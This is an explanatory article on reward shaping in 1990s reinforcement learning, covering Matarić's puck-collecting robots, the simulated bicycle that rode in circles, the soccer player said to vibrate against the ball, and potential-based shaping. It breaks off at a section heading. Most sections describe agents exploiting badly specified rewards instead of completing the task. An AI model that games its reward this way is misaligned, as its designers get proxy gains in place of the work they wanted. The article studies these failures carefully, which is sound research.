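# Reward-shaping loops in 1990s reinforcement learning and the origin of potential-based shaping

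## What is reward shaping, and why did researchers in the 1990s use it?

In reward shaping, the designer of a reinforcement learning task adds rewards for partial progress, so that the learning program (the agent) gets feedback before it first completes the task. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Robot builders took up reward shaping in the early 1990s. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and kept collecting its extra reward. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which extra rewards leave an agent's best behaviour unchanged.

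### A small navigation task

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested their own method on a 20-by-20 grid, which they call a minimal working example of the bicycle problem. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step. Reaching the goal earns a positive reward (say 1), and every other move earns 0. An attempt, or episode, ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps.

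This is a Markov decision process, which models a task as states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The states here are the squares and the actions are the four moves. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after each action. On this grid a move to the right always goes right, but a robot whose wheels slip may end up somewhere else. The process is called "Markov" because, as Laud (2004) explains in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the best decision at any time depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there.

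A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. For example, "Go right until you meet the wall, then go down" is a good policy for the grid. To compare policies, we use the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the value in the grid experiment, the shortest route of 38 moves has a return of 0.99³⁷, or about 0.69, while a wandering route of 100 moves has a return of about 0.37. Discounting is the only thing in this task that makes the short route better than the long one. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state.

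The Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the agent stands just to the left of the goal and will behave optimally after its next move. Moving right has a Q-value of 1. Moving left adds two steps, so its Q-value is 0.99², about 0.98. An agent that has all the Q-values of an optimal policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each square.

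It doesn't know them, of course, and has to estimate them. Harutyunyan and colleagues used a standard algorithm for this, Sarsa, which in its simplest form keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After every move it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and the action taken, r is the reward that followed, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the action the agent chooses there (the five letters give the algorithm its name). The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and the sum of the reward and the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but in the grid experiment it chose at random one time in ten so that it would keep trying alternatives.

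### Why a reward at the goal is not enough

Suppose the table starts at zero. Until the agent reaches the goal by luck, every move earns 0 and every estimate is 0, so the term in brackets is 0, the table doesn't change, and the agent learns nothing. On a grid of this size, an agent that picks each move at random needs about 3,000 moves on average to find the far corner, about 80 times the length of the shortest route.

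Even then the first success teaches it very little. Only the entry for the final move changes, and with a learning rate of 0.05 it goes from 0 to 0.05. The move before that one gains something only when the agent comes through the same squares again, and so on backwards from the goal. (There are variants of Sarsa that spread the news over several earlier moves at once, but they too have to wait for the first success.)

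A grid of 400 squares is relatively easy to learn. In larger tasks, as Laud points out, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a state. *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994), an MIT thesis about groups of mobile robots, put the number of trials needed at hundreds of thousands for states of up to ten bits, even in tidy simulated worlds. The underlying difficulty is working out which of many earlier decisions deserve credit for a late reward, known as the temporal credit assignment problem. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) illustrates it with a soccer player who receives credit or blame only after someone scores.

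Designers, though, usually know something about the task. In the grid, they can see that moves right and down are good. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) concluded that many techniques worked on small problems but very few scaled up, and they recommended building in this kind of knowledge. Adding reward is about the simplest way to do that, because every reinforcement learning algorithm already accepts rewards. The reward at the goal, called the base reward, defines the task and stays the same. The designer adds a shaping reward, such as a small amount for each move right or down. The agent learns from the sum of the two, so its very first move right changes the table.

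### From rats to robots

The word "shaping" comes from operant conditioning, the study of how reward and punishment change what an animal does. In a Skinner box, an animal learns to press a lever for food. Laud explains that it learns faster if the experimenter feeds it for approaching the lever than if the experimenter waits for it to hit the lever by accident. Harutyunyan and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Skinner's 1938 work with a rat. *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theory* connects it with a 1943 project in which Skinner trained pigeons to guide missiles. He first rewarded rough approximations of the behaviour, then required closer ones as the birds improved.

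The animal trainer rewarded progress and raised the standard at the same time. Machine learning researchers borrowed both methods, often separately, and called each one "shaping". *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) distinguishes between starting an agent on easier versions of a task that gradually becomes harder and giving it intermediate rewards on a task that stays the same. The terminology was not settled in the 1990s. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore used "shaping" for the sequence of easier problems and listed frequent, local reward under a separate name. Konidaris and Barto cite the bicycle paper for the easier-task meaning, though its circling agent is a famous example of intermediate rewards.

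The 1999 theorem is about added reward, which is less like animal training than it seems. A trainer who raises the standard stops feeding the rat for its first clumsy approaches, whereas a shaping reward written as a fixed rule is given every time the agent repeats the same partial progress.

### What the early experiments rewarded

Robot builders had been rewarding progress for some years before Matarić's thesis. Matarić's review of earlier work includes a six-legged robot that Maes and Brooks trained to walk in 1990, using immediate feedback from a contact sensor on its belly and a wheel that estimated its progress. It also includes a box-pushing robot from 1991. Mahadevan and Connell added subgoals to make that robot's reward more immediate, and found that it needed them. Gullapalli and Barto (1992) used shaping to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard. Lu and colleagues summarise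 this last study in one sentence and don't mention the individual rewards or any side effect.

Matarić's own experiment is the best documented of the period. Up to four wheeled robots with grippers had to collect pucks and carry them to a home region. Grasping, dropping and avoiding obstacles were built in. Each robot had to learn when to use four ready-made behaviours: wandering, homing, dispersing and resting. It chose among them using four yes-or-no conditions (whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night by an internal clock). Pairing the 16 possible combinations of conditions with the four behaviours gives a table of 64 entries.

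There were two kinds of reward. The first, which Matarić called a heterogeneous reward function, paid for events. A robot earned reward for grasping a puck, for dropping one at home and for "waking up" at home when the clock turned to day. It received a penalty for dropping a puck anywhere else or for waking up away from home. The second kind, the progress estimators, worked while a behaviour was still going on. One of them switched on when another robot came close, and gave reward if the distance between the two grew and a penalty if it didn't. The other switched on when the robot picked up a puck:

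- nearer to home: a positive reward
- farther from home: a negative reward
- no change: nothing

A robot that carried a puck toward home and then back out was rewarded on the way in and penalized on the way out. Matarić specifies only the signs of the two amounts, not their sizes, so it's unclear whether they would have cancelled out.

Matarić compared three set-ups in 20 15-minute trials each and scored them by how much of a hand-derived best policy the robots learned. With Q-learning (a close relative of Sarsa) and a single reward for delivering a puck, the robots learned at most a third of the policy. With rewards for all the events, they learned around 60% on average. With the progress estimators added as well, they learned at least two thirds. The first improvement can't be credited to the extra rewards alone, because Matarić also replaced Q-learning with an algorithm that simply added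 up the rewards each behaviour had earned under each condition. The third set-up used the same algorithm as the second, so comparing those two is a fair test of the progress estimators, which helped even though radio delays often made the robots' estimates of their own positions wrong.

In the thesis, Matarić describes the usual way of putting knowledge into rewards as ad hoc, and warns that estimates of progress can be biased, inconsistent and occasionally incorrect. Matarić also worried about "fortuitous" rewards. For example, a robot with a puck might roll into the home region while dodging an obstacle, and it would then associate dodging with getting home. To counter this, Matarić proposed the progress estimator, whose steady reward for approaching home would outweigh the occasional lucky one.

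Robots that were rewarded only for events kept wandering and grasping at the expense of homing, whose reward came later. This result comes closer to the later trouble with shaping, because an easy intermediate reward was pulling the robots away from the rest of the job. Matarić attributed the problem to too little feedback and added more, which worked in this case. Matarić argued that the separate rewards did not conflict because they all contributed to one overall goal. That was true of this design, but Matarić offered no general test for it. The thesis does not list a robot circling to collect progress rewards among the dangers.

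In *Robot shaping* (1994), Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots, mostly in simple reactive behaviour. The robots learned using classifier systems, which are sets of condition-and-action rules that a genetic algorithm revises. Training worked best when the training strategy and the robot's architecture both matched the structure of the desired behaviour. Behaviour learned in simulation transferred smoothly to the real robots.

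*Incremental Robot Shaping*, which Dorigo and Colombetti later wrote with Urzelai and Floreano, makes it clearer what they rewarded. It describes a "reinforcement program", software that evaluates the robot's behaviour and gives reward or punishment, and treats this program as a high-level specification of what the robot should do. On that view, the trainer's judgement defines the task, so there is no base reward for the extra reward to distort. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) came closer to the arrangement that Ng, Harada and Russell would analyse by combining a trainer's immediate rewards with the ordinary delayed reward in Q-learning. They expected this to speed up learning considerably if the trainer could judge which actions helped lead to the goal.

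Urzelai and colleagues also warned, in a paper whose preliminary version appeared in 1998, that when a trained robot misbehaves, either it has failed to learn what its trainers taught, or it has learned correctly and they taught it the wrong thing. They wanted engineers to check for the two separately, and thought that showing a robot had been taught the right thing might be "far from trivial" in practice. They did not say what form a wrong lesson might take. Harutyunyan and colleagues credit Randløv and Alstrøm, whose bicycle work also appeared in 1998, with uncovering one form, in which an agent keeps circling to collect extra reward and never reaches the goal.

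## Why did the 1998 bicycle agent ride in circles?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. A penalty for falling was enough to teach balancing. To teach the agent to reach the goal, they added a reward for riding towards it but no penalty for riding away, so the agent rode in circles.

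### Learning to stay upright

Jette Randløv was a doctoral student in Preben Alstrøm's group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. Randløv (1998) explained the balancing task to readers of a Danish magazine in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received five numbers: the angle of the handlebars and its rate of change, and the bicycle's tilt from the vertical, with the tilt's velocity and acceleration. It then chose a torque for the handlebars (left, right or none) and a sideways shift of the rider's weight (2 centimetres left, 2 right or none), which makes nine possible actions. Randløv included the weight shift because a cyclist at a good speed often turns by leaning slightly into the bend, without turning the handlebars.

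The simulator moved forward a hundredth of a second at a time and added some random wobble to the rider's position. The bicycle fell when its tilt passed π/15 radians, or 12 degrees, according to Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, who borrowed the simulator. (Their paper dates from 2000, and 2013 is the year of its online copy. Ng is the Andrew Ng of the 1999 theorem.)

A fall earned −1 and every other step earned 0. Randløv, in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the settings for this task: a learning rate α of 0.5, a discount factor γ of 0.99, and a third number, λ, of 0.95. The λ belongs to Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads the news of a reward over several earlier moves. Each pair of state and action has a trace, e, which jumps to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and then shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step. The agent computes the same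 gap as in plain Sarsa, here called δ, but uses it to correct every pair (x, b) in proportion to its trace:

Q(x, b) ← Q(x, b) + α δ e(x, b)

When the bicycle falls, the traces are a good guess at how guilty each recent choice was, as Randløv puts it in the Danish article. With the settings above, γλ is about 0.94, so each trace halves about every 11 steps, or roughly a ninth of a second.

In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Later the agent managed 30 or 40 metres at a time. Randløv stopped the training when the agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds, a ride of 2.8 kilometres at 2.8 metres per second. Reaching that point took about 500 falls on average over 40 agents.

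In the balancing task, an agent that never falls gets a return of 0, the highest possible, whatever path it takes. Riding in circles forever is therefore a perfect solution, and the reward gives the agent no incentive to head anywhere in particular.

The Danish article also gives a rule that rewards should be chosen so that an agent solves the task by maximizing them. The −1 for falling follows this rule. The story of the circles suggests that the reward for approaching the goal clearly did not, but this is less certain.

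### Adding a goal

The goal was a disc with a radius of 10 metres, 1,000 metres from the start. From the start, it covers a little over one degree of the horizon. Even a bicycle that held a straight line in a random direction would hit it only about once in 314 tries, and a beginner that falls after 7 metres can't reach it. This is a much worse form of the grid task's late-reward problem, so it's easy to see why Randløv and Alstrøm wanted to reward progress.

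Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a sixth number, the direction of the goal relative to the bicycle. They left out the distance, so the agent could not tell a goal 900 metres away from one 100 metres away. They also split the work between two neural networks, one to keep the balance and one to steer towards the goal. This division fits a remark in Randløv's macro-actions paper that an agent about to fall has to forget where it is relative to the goal, and that this information might only distract it. Konidaris and Barto presumably cite the bicycle paper as a case of starting with an easier problem because balancing came before reaching the goal.

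In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". They pointed out that their own reward function rewarded this. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides from Toronto, but omits the second cause they gave, that circles of a certain radius are physically stable on a bicycle.

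### What a lap is worth

To estimate how much reward circling earned, we can assume that the extra reward was proportional to the distance the bicycle gained on the goal, and measure that reward in metres. The arithmetic that follows is not Randløv and Alstrøm's.

Take a circle of radius r whose centre lies at a distance D from the goal, with D greater than r. On each lap the bicycle's distance from the goal swings between D − r and D + r. On one half of the lap it gains 2r metres and earns credit for all of them. On the other half it loses 2r metres, and this costs nothing. A lap is therefore worth 2r. At speed v it takes 2πr/v seconds, so the credit comes in at a rate of

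2r ÷ (2πr/v) = v/π

or about 0.89 metres per second when v is 2.8. The radius has dropped out. A lap of the 50-metre circle is worth 100 metres and a lap of the 20-metre circle only 40, but the large lap takes 112 seconds and the small one 45. So the reward can't have been what made the agent choose circles of 20–50 metres over smaller or larger ones.

A straight ride earns 2.8 metres of credit per second, more than three times as much as circling, but it ends after about 357 seconds, when the bicycle reaches the goal with 1,000 metres of credit. The circling agent has earned far less by then, but it keeps earning. If later rewards count in full, its total matches the straight ride's after π × 357 seconds, or about 1,120 seconds, and is higher from then on. Any reward for reaching the goal would delay that point.

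The bicycle could earn more on other loops than on circles. On any closed path, it has to lose every metre it gains towards the goal, so its gains are at most half the distance it rides. At a constant speed v, it can't earn more than v/2, or 1.4 metres per second. It comes close to this limit on a long, narrow oval pointed at the goal, earning 1.34 metres per second if the straights are 100 metres long and the turns have a radius of 4 metres.

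| Path | Credit per second | After 357 s | After 1,000 s | After 2,500 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 2.8 until arrival | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Circle of any radius | 0.89 | 318 | 891 | 2,228 |
| Long, narrow oval (upper limit) | 1.4 | 500 | 1,400 | 3,500 |

Without discounting, an agent with unlimited time earns more reward by looping than by reaching the goal, and in that sense the reward was faulty. But if each attempt stops after 1,000 seconds, as in the balancing task, riding straight to the goal earns more than the circle but less than the oval.

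### Rewarded, but probably not optimal

Discounting can make the straight ride worth more than circling. If the goal task kept the balancing task's γ of 0.99 for each hundredth of a second, a reward one second away would count for 37% of its size, and a reward ten seconds away for about 0.004%. The circling agent's advantage begins only after 357 seconds, when a reward's weight would be below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Until then, the straight ride earns credit at the highest rate the bicycle can reach. For circling to come out ahead, γ would have to be above roughly 0.99999 per step.

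With settings similar to those Randløv used for balancing, then, the best policy under this reward was to turn towards the goal and ride to it. An agent that rode in circles collected reward but did not maximize it. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote only that the circling was rewarded, which is true with or without discounting.

Klassen's slides begin with a small undiscounted track on which a bonus for moving in the right direction makes circling better than finishing. They then present the bicycle as proof that the problem "isn't just a contrived artificial example". The bicycle example shows that an agent given a one-sided bonus can circle in practice, but it doesn't show that circling was the best thing the agent could have done.

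The same discount factor may explain why the agent didn't find something better, though Randløv and Alstrøm did not test this. When a bicycle on a 20-metre circle points straight at the goal, its discounted credit is 2.8 metres if it stops turning and rides on, and about 2.75 metres if it stays on the circle. On a 50-metre circle, the difference is about a third of one percent. An agent that learns from noisy trials, and sometimes falls over, could easily miss differences this small.

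Half of all possible headings, those that point away from the goal, earn no reward, so a turn that keeps the bicycle within that half has no immediate effect on its reward. If the bicycle points straight away from the goal and stays on the 20-metre circle, it earns nothing for the next 11 seconds. By then, discounting has reduced the reward for a metre of progress to that for about a hundredth of a millimetre. If it turned as sharply as it could without falling, it would start to earn reward after about two seconds, discounted to a tenth of its full value, but a sharp turn brings it close to the tilt at which it falls and receives a penalty of 1.

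A penalty for riding away would have distinguished these headings from one another. A bicycle pointing straight away from the goal would lose 2.8 metres of discounted credit by holding its course, and less if it turned. On this explanation, the missing penalty mattered because it left the agent without guidance for half of every lap. The net reward for a whole lap, which the usual account emphasizes, was too far in the future to influence the agent.

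The agent had also never experienced an end to the reward for riding straight towards the goal. That reward stops only when the bicycle reaches the goal, and an agent that circles within 50 metres of the start never gets there. In all its data, riding towards the goal was rewarded at the full rate.

(All of this depends on the goal task having used a discount factor near 0.99 and a reward proportional to distance. A reward for pointing in the right direction, for example, would have given different amounts per lap.)

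### Why 20 to 50 metres?

Credit per second doesn't depend on the radius, so something else must determine the size of the circles, most likely the second cause that Randløv and Alstrøm gave.

A bicycle has to lean to ride in a circle. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, derives the relation from the balance of torques:

R = v² / (g sin A)

Here R is the radius of the path, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and A the angle of lean. At 2.8 metres per second, a circle with a radius of 20 metres requires a lean of 2.3 degrees, and one with a radius of 50 metres requires 0.9 degrees. The simulated bicycle could lean 12 degrees before it fell, enough for a radius of about 4 metres, so the agent's circles were well within the limit.

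The rider's weight shift alone could produce the circles. If the centre of mass is a metre above the road (a round figure for an adult on a bicycle), moving it 2 centimetres to one side has the same effect as a lean of about 1.1 degrees. An agent that always shifted its weight to the left and steered to keep the frame upright would ride in a circle with a radius of about 40 metres.

To go straight, the agent has to keep its average lean at almost exactly zero, which the balancing task didn't teach it to do. A habit of leaning one degree to the left carries no penalty as long as the bicycle stays up, but it bends the path into a circle of 46 metres. We should therefore expect circles of about this size from an agent that has learned to balance and has a slight bias to one side, even before anyone rewards it for progress.

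The formula gives the lean needed to ride in a steady circle, but it doesn't show that the circle is stable, meaning that a disturbed bicycle returns to it. For that we rely on Randløv and Alstrøm's statement. The relevant stability is also that of a simulated bicycle. In the balancing model that Randløv described in the magazine, the front fork was vertical instead of sloping like a real bicycle's, which made the equations easier to derive but the bicycle harder to ride.

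It seems likely that the bicycle's physics caused the circling and the reward failed to correct it. An agent with a slight lean and no sense of direction would drift in a circle whatever the reward. The bonus for approaching the goal then rewarded it on half of each lap, with no penalty for moving away on the other half.

### Around the start or around the goal?

The story has changed in retelling. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely copied list of cases in which a program meets its stated objective but not the intended one, includes the bicycle. The entry correctly gives both causes, that the designers did not punish moving away and that the loop was physically stable. Klassen's quotation cuts off the second. But the entry has the agent "circle around the goal", while Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled the starting point, a kilometre from the goal. The entry cites their paper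 and credits Gwern Branwen, whose website has a collection of similar examples.

This mistake breaks the explanation, because a bicycle that rides in a circle centred on the goal always stays at the same distance from it and would earn nothing from a reward for progress. If the centre of the circle is a few metres from the goal, the bicycle earns credit for twice that offset on each lap. With a 30-metre radius and a 5-metre offset, that is 10 metres a lap, compared with 60 for the same circle around the start. The one-sided reward gives full credit only when the whole goal lies outside the circle.

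The altered version also describes a different failure. The actual agent never left the area where it started, but in the altered version it rides a kilometre in the right direction and then fails to cover the last stretch. This makes it sound like a program that has found the reward and is exploiting it.

### Getting to the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm reported that the circling occurred in their "first experiments", and they later solved the combined task. According to Ng and Jordan, though, the 1998 agents still took indirect routes, riding about 7 kilometres to reach a goal 1 kilometre away. The best single ride was about 1.7 kilometres. At 2.8 metres per second, a 7-kilometre ride takes 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for a direct 1-kilometre ride.

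The most direct way to fix a one-sided reward is to penalise each metre lost as much as it rewards each metre gained. Without discounting, the rewards around any closed path then add up to zero. Discounting requires a small correction, which potential-based shaping supplies. Ng and Jordan used a two-sided reward on the same simulator, proportional to progress towards the goal and negative when the bicycle moved away. Like Randløv and Alstrøm, they did not let the agent know its distance from the goal, and in training they treated the goal as infinitely far away.

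They ran their method ten times and tested each of the ten policies on 50 rides. The policies' median distances ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 kilometres, and the longest of the 500 rides was also about 1.07 kilometres. A ride can be shorter than a kilometre because the goal is 10 metres in radius. All the rides were far shorter than the best one from 1998.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to the reward, because Ng and Jordan changed nearly everything else as well. They directly adjusted the weights of a formula that turns 15 hand-picked features of the state into a torque and a weight shift, instead of using Sarsa to estimate Q-values. The agent could choose any torque and any shift within the permitted range, not just one of nine combinations. To compare two settings of the weights fairly, they tried both on the same 30 starting positions with the same random wobbles.

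They changed little about how far ahead the agent looked. Their discount factor was 0.998, and they cut off each simulated ride after 500 steps, which is five seconds or 14 metres of riding. An agent trained on rides this short can't learn anything about the value of a whole lap, let alone of a kilometre. It still learned to ride almost straight to the goal. This fits the idea that the 1998 agent needed a useful signal in every direction more than foresight, but an experiment that changed only the sign of the reward for retreating would be much better evidence.

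Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, later changed the physics instead of the reward. The agent learns an easier task first, as a child starts with training wheels, and returns to the original task when the physics is back to normal. Because the rewards stay the same, there is no added bonus for progress that the agent could collect by riding in circles.

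The designer must be able to change the physics, which is simple in a simulator and often impossible with a real robot. Changing the physics also does little for navigation by itself. A bicycle that is easier to balance falls less often, but the goal is still a kilometre away, and an agent with no reward for progress still has to find it by luck.

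## What is known about the soccer player that vibrated against the ball?

The bicycle story is often told alongside a second-hand one about soccer. David Andre and Astro Teller supposedly gave a soccer player extra reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. Their paper about their simulated soccer team doesn't mention this behaviour.

### Where the story comes from

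According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, the player learned to get to the ball and "vibrate", touching it as fast as possible. The page credits this to Andre and Teller "in Ng et al 1999", the paper with the theorem about shaping rewards. So Ng, Harada and Russell were describing other people's experience. Andre was also at Berkeley by then, and they probably heard about it in conversation.

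Later versions of the story add almost nothing. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* repeats Branwen's sentence nearly word for word and credits Branwen, so the two count as one source. The list is a copy of DeepMind's collection, which drew on existing lists (DeepMind, 2020). Parr's lecture slides from Brown University, *Shaping* (2024), add that the player "never tries to score" but give no source. Klassen's slides on the 1999 paper do not mention the soccer player.

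The same retellings are unreliable about the bicycle story, which we can check. On Branwen's page, the bicycle circles the goal instead of the starting point, and *Specification Gaming Examples* contains the same mistake. Parr attributes the circling to accumulated reward for balancing, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm attributed it to a reward for riding towards the goal. Details of the soccer story such as "never tries to score" therefore deserve little weight.

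Most of Branwen's page is about another story, in which a neural network meant to recognise tanks had instead learned to recognise the weather or the time of day. Branwen looked for its original source for years and concluded that it probably never happened. The soccer story is better sourced, and something like it probably did happen. It is about two named researchers who were working on simulated soccer at the time, and Ng, Harada and Russell printed it within about a year of the tournament those two entered. But only Parr's retelling mentions a reward for scoring goals, and no retelling gives the size of the rewards, what counted as a touch or which learning method Andre and Teller used, so nobody can check from them why the player vibrated.

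### How touching can pay better than scoring

According to Parr, the accumulated reward for touching the ball eclipsed the reward for scoring. As an invented example, suppose a goal is worth 1, a touch is worth 0.1, and the player can touch the ball five times a second. Two seconds of touching then earn as much as a goal. In a ten-minute match, the player could touch the ball 3,000 times and earn as much as it would from 300 goals.

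A player can earn the reward for touching the ball while dribbling towards the goal, but scoring interrupts that contact. The ball leaves the player's feet when the player shoots, and play restarts from the centre after a goal. With these numbers, scoring is worthwhile only if the player loses less than two seconds of contact with the ball.

Discounting favours the soccer player's touches over goals because the touches come sooner, although it could have made the straight ride the better choice for the bicycle. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, touching the ball every fifth of a second forever, for a reward of 0.1 each time, has a return of 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99²), or about 5. A goal with a reward of 1 is worth only 0.37 now if it is ten seconds away, and a player that scored every ten seconds forever would have a return of about 0.58 from its goals.

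The designer could make each touch worth less. For 3,000 touches to add up to less than one goal, each touch has to be worth less than 1/3,000 of a goal. That limit changes with the length of the match and the speed of the player. A beginner's first touch would also earn 300 times less than before, which weakens the guidance the reward was supposed to give.

### Darwin United

Andre and Teller entered a team called Darwin United in the 1998 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes eleven simulated players. Some RoboCup leagues use physical robots, but Salon's *Software that writes software* (1999) described these players as "purely software creations". If the vibrating player belonged to this project, the "soccer robot" of the retellings was a simulated player.

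Andre and Teller evolved the team by genetic programming, in which a computer scores a population of programs on a task and builds the next generation mainly from the better ones. Crossover exchanges pieces of code between two programs, and mutation replaces a piece with new random code. Each member of Andre and Teller's population was a whole team, with a program for each player and a set of shared subroutines. A player's program ran every tenth of a second and selected a turn, dash or kick.

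Sarsa, the learning method in the grid and bicycle tasks, changes its estimates after every move, whereas genetic programming only needs a score at the end of a game. An evolved player doesn't learn during a match, so if it vibrates, it does so because programs that vibrated scored well in earlier generations.

Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso had written that trying to learn intelligent behaviour straight from the simulator's basic commands was futile. Andre and Teller wanted to show otherwise, but they gave the evolutionary process some help. They spent about two hours writing crude subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it, which evolution could then change. They also wrote a scoring system that gave credit for good play before a team had scored any goals.

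### A score with ranked parts

Andre and Teller's scores work like golf scores, with lower ones better. The parts are listed here from least to most important:

| Part of the score | What it depends on | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Whether the player moves and sees the ball closer than at the start | 1/1000 |
| Kicking the ball | Kicking, with a penalty for not kicking a ball within reach | 1/100 |
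| Sides | How long the ball is on the team's own half | 1/10 |
| Being "alive" | A penalty unless the player turns and runs forward at least once | 0.1 to 1 |
| Scoring a goal | One point off for each goal | 1 to 10 |
| Winning the game | 10 points for a win, 30 for a tie, 40 for a loss | Tens |

The parts of the score are scaled like the places in a decimal number. Each part is meant to outweigh all the lesser parts combined, just as 1.000 is larger than 0.999. Suppose one team loses 3–0 but gets a perfect score for nearness, kicking and sides, for a total of 40. Another team loses 3–1 and does as badly as possible on those three parts, though its players do all turn and run. Its total is 40 − 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001, or 39.111, so it still ranks higher, because a lower total is better.

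The ranking is less strict among the small parts because they can vary by fractions. A team that is 0.05 better at kicking gains only 0.0005 after scaling. Nearness is worth up to 0.001, so a large enough difference in it can cancel that gain. This hardly matters for goals and wins, which come in whole units.

The kicking part of the score is also capped. It runs from 0 to 1 before scaling, so however often a player kicks during a match, it can never change the total by more than 0.01, a hundredth of a goal. Andre and Teller's scoring did not forbid vibrating, and a player that stood over the ball and kicked it at every opportunity might well get full marks for this part.

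They combined this with a series of increasingly difficult games. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. Next it faced "kicking posts", players that stayed in one spot and kicked the ball away when it came close, and then the 1997 champions from Humboldt University. If it scored against the champions, it played three more games against other successful teams. A team that did too badly at any stage received the worst possible score for the games it missed, so one that only stayed close to the ball would have failed at the first stage.

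In the earliest generations, when hardly any team can score, the small parts of the fitness function determine which teams breed. Once a team can score regularly, these parts have no appreciable effect. Andre and Teller thought this let them help the team at the start and still leave it to find its own way of playing.

The ceiling is harder to use with an agent that receives a reward after every move. Whether the next touch earns a reward would depend on how many touches the agent has already made, so the state would have to include a running count. The 1999 theorem instead restricts the form of each reward.

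Darwin United won one game, lost one and drew one, and 17 teams placed above it. (Salon reported that it came 17th of 36, which would put 16 teams above it.) It drew with the team that won its group, and Andre and Teller credited the draw to an offside trap that had evolved in the games against the 1997 champions. The result was respectable for an evolved team, but we can't tell from it how much the ranked scoring contributed, because they reported no comparison with a team evolved under different scoring.

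### The Maryland team of 1997

*Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97*, by Sean Luke, describes an earlier attempt at the University of Maryland to evolve a soccer team. Luke's group first based fitness, the score used for breeding, on a mixture of goals, time in possession of the ball, the ball's average position, successful passes and other factors. In these early runs, the whole population converged on very poor play. The group then switched to goal difference alone, and the problem went away.

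The most troublesome of the poor strategies was "kiddie-soccer", in which every player chases the ball and, unlike the vibrating player, tries to kick it into the goal. Luke explains that the strategy took over because early teams had almost no defence, so it won games. It would therefore also have earned a good score if only goals had counted. Credit for possession and ball position may have made the problem worse by penalizing teams that kept players back before their defence was good enough to prevent goals, but Luke did not test this.

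After the fitness measure was changed, players began to hang back near their own goal, and later teams spread out over the field and passed. The team won its first two matches against opponents with hand-written strategies. Luke calls the observations about how play developed "admittedly anecdotal", because the final run alone took several months and the group could not repeat it. The same caution applies to the apparent effect of changing the fitness measure.

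Goal difference worked partly because Luke's group gave the programs ready-made functions for intercepting the ball and kicking it at the goal. With these, even some players in the random first generation could score. Scores in the early games were very high, although Luke had expected many of them to end 0–0. Darwin United started with cruder skills, and Andre and Teller found that teams had to evolve somewhat before they could score reliably, even on an empty field. If goals had been the only measure, most of their first teams would have looked equally bad.

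### Was the ranking a response to the vibrating?

Andre and Teller write that they used a list of partial scores to avoid learning only from games won or points scored. They explain ranking kicking far below scoring by saying that winning is the only real measure of success. They don't cite a player vibrating against the ball as a reason for either choice. They thank Luke for advice, so they may have known about the trouble with mixed fitness measures without having run into it themselves.

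The dates also don't show whether the vibrating player came before or after the ranked score, since RoboCup-98 took place in July 1998 and the story appeared in print in 1999. The player may have been an early version of Darwin United, or it may have come from a separate reinforcement learning experiment. Reinforcement learning would fit the term "reward shaping" in the retellings better than genetic programming does.

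## How can extra reward make a loop pay, and how does a potential stop it?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged. Utility theory already showed that positive linear transformations, such as doubling every reward, do. They proved that a designer can also add the difference in potential between one state and the next without changing the optimal policy. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping, including the bicycle and soccer examples, to extra rewards that lack this form.

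### A ring where circling pays

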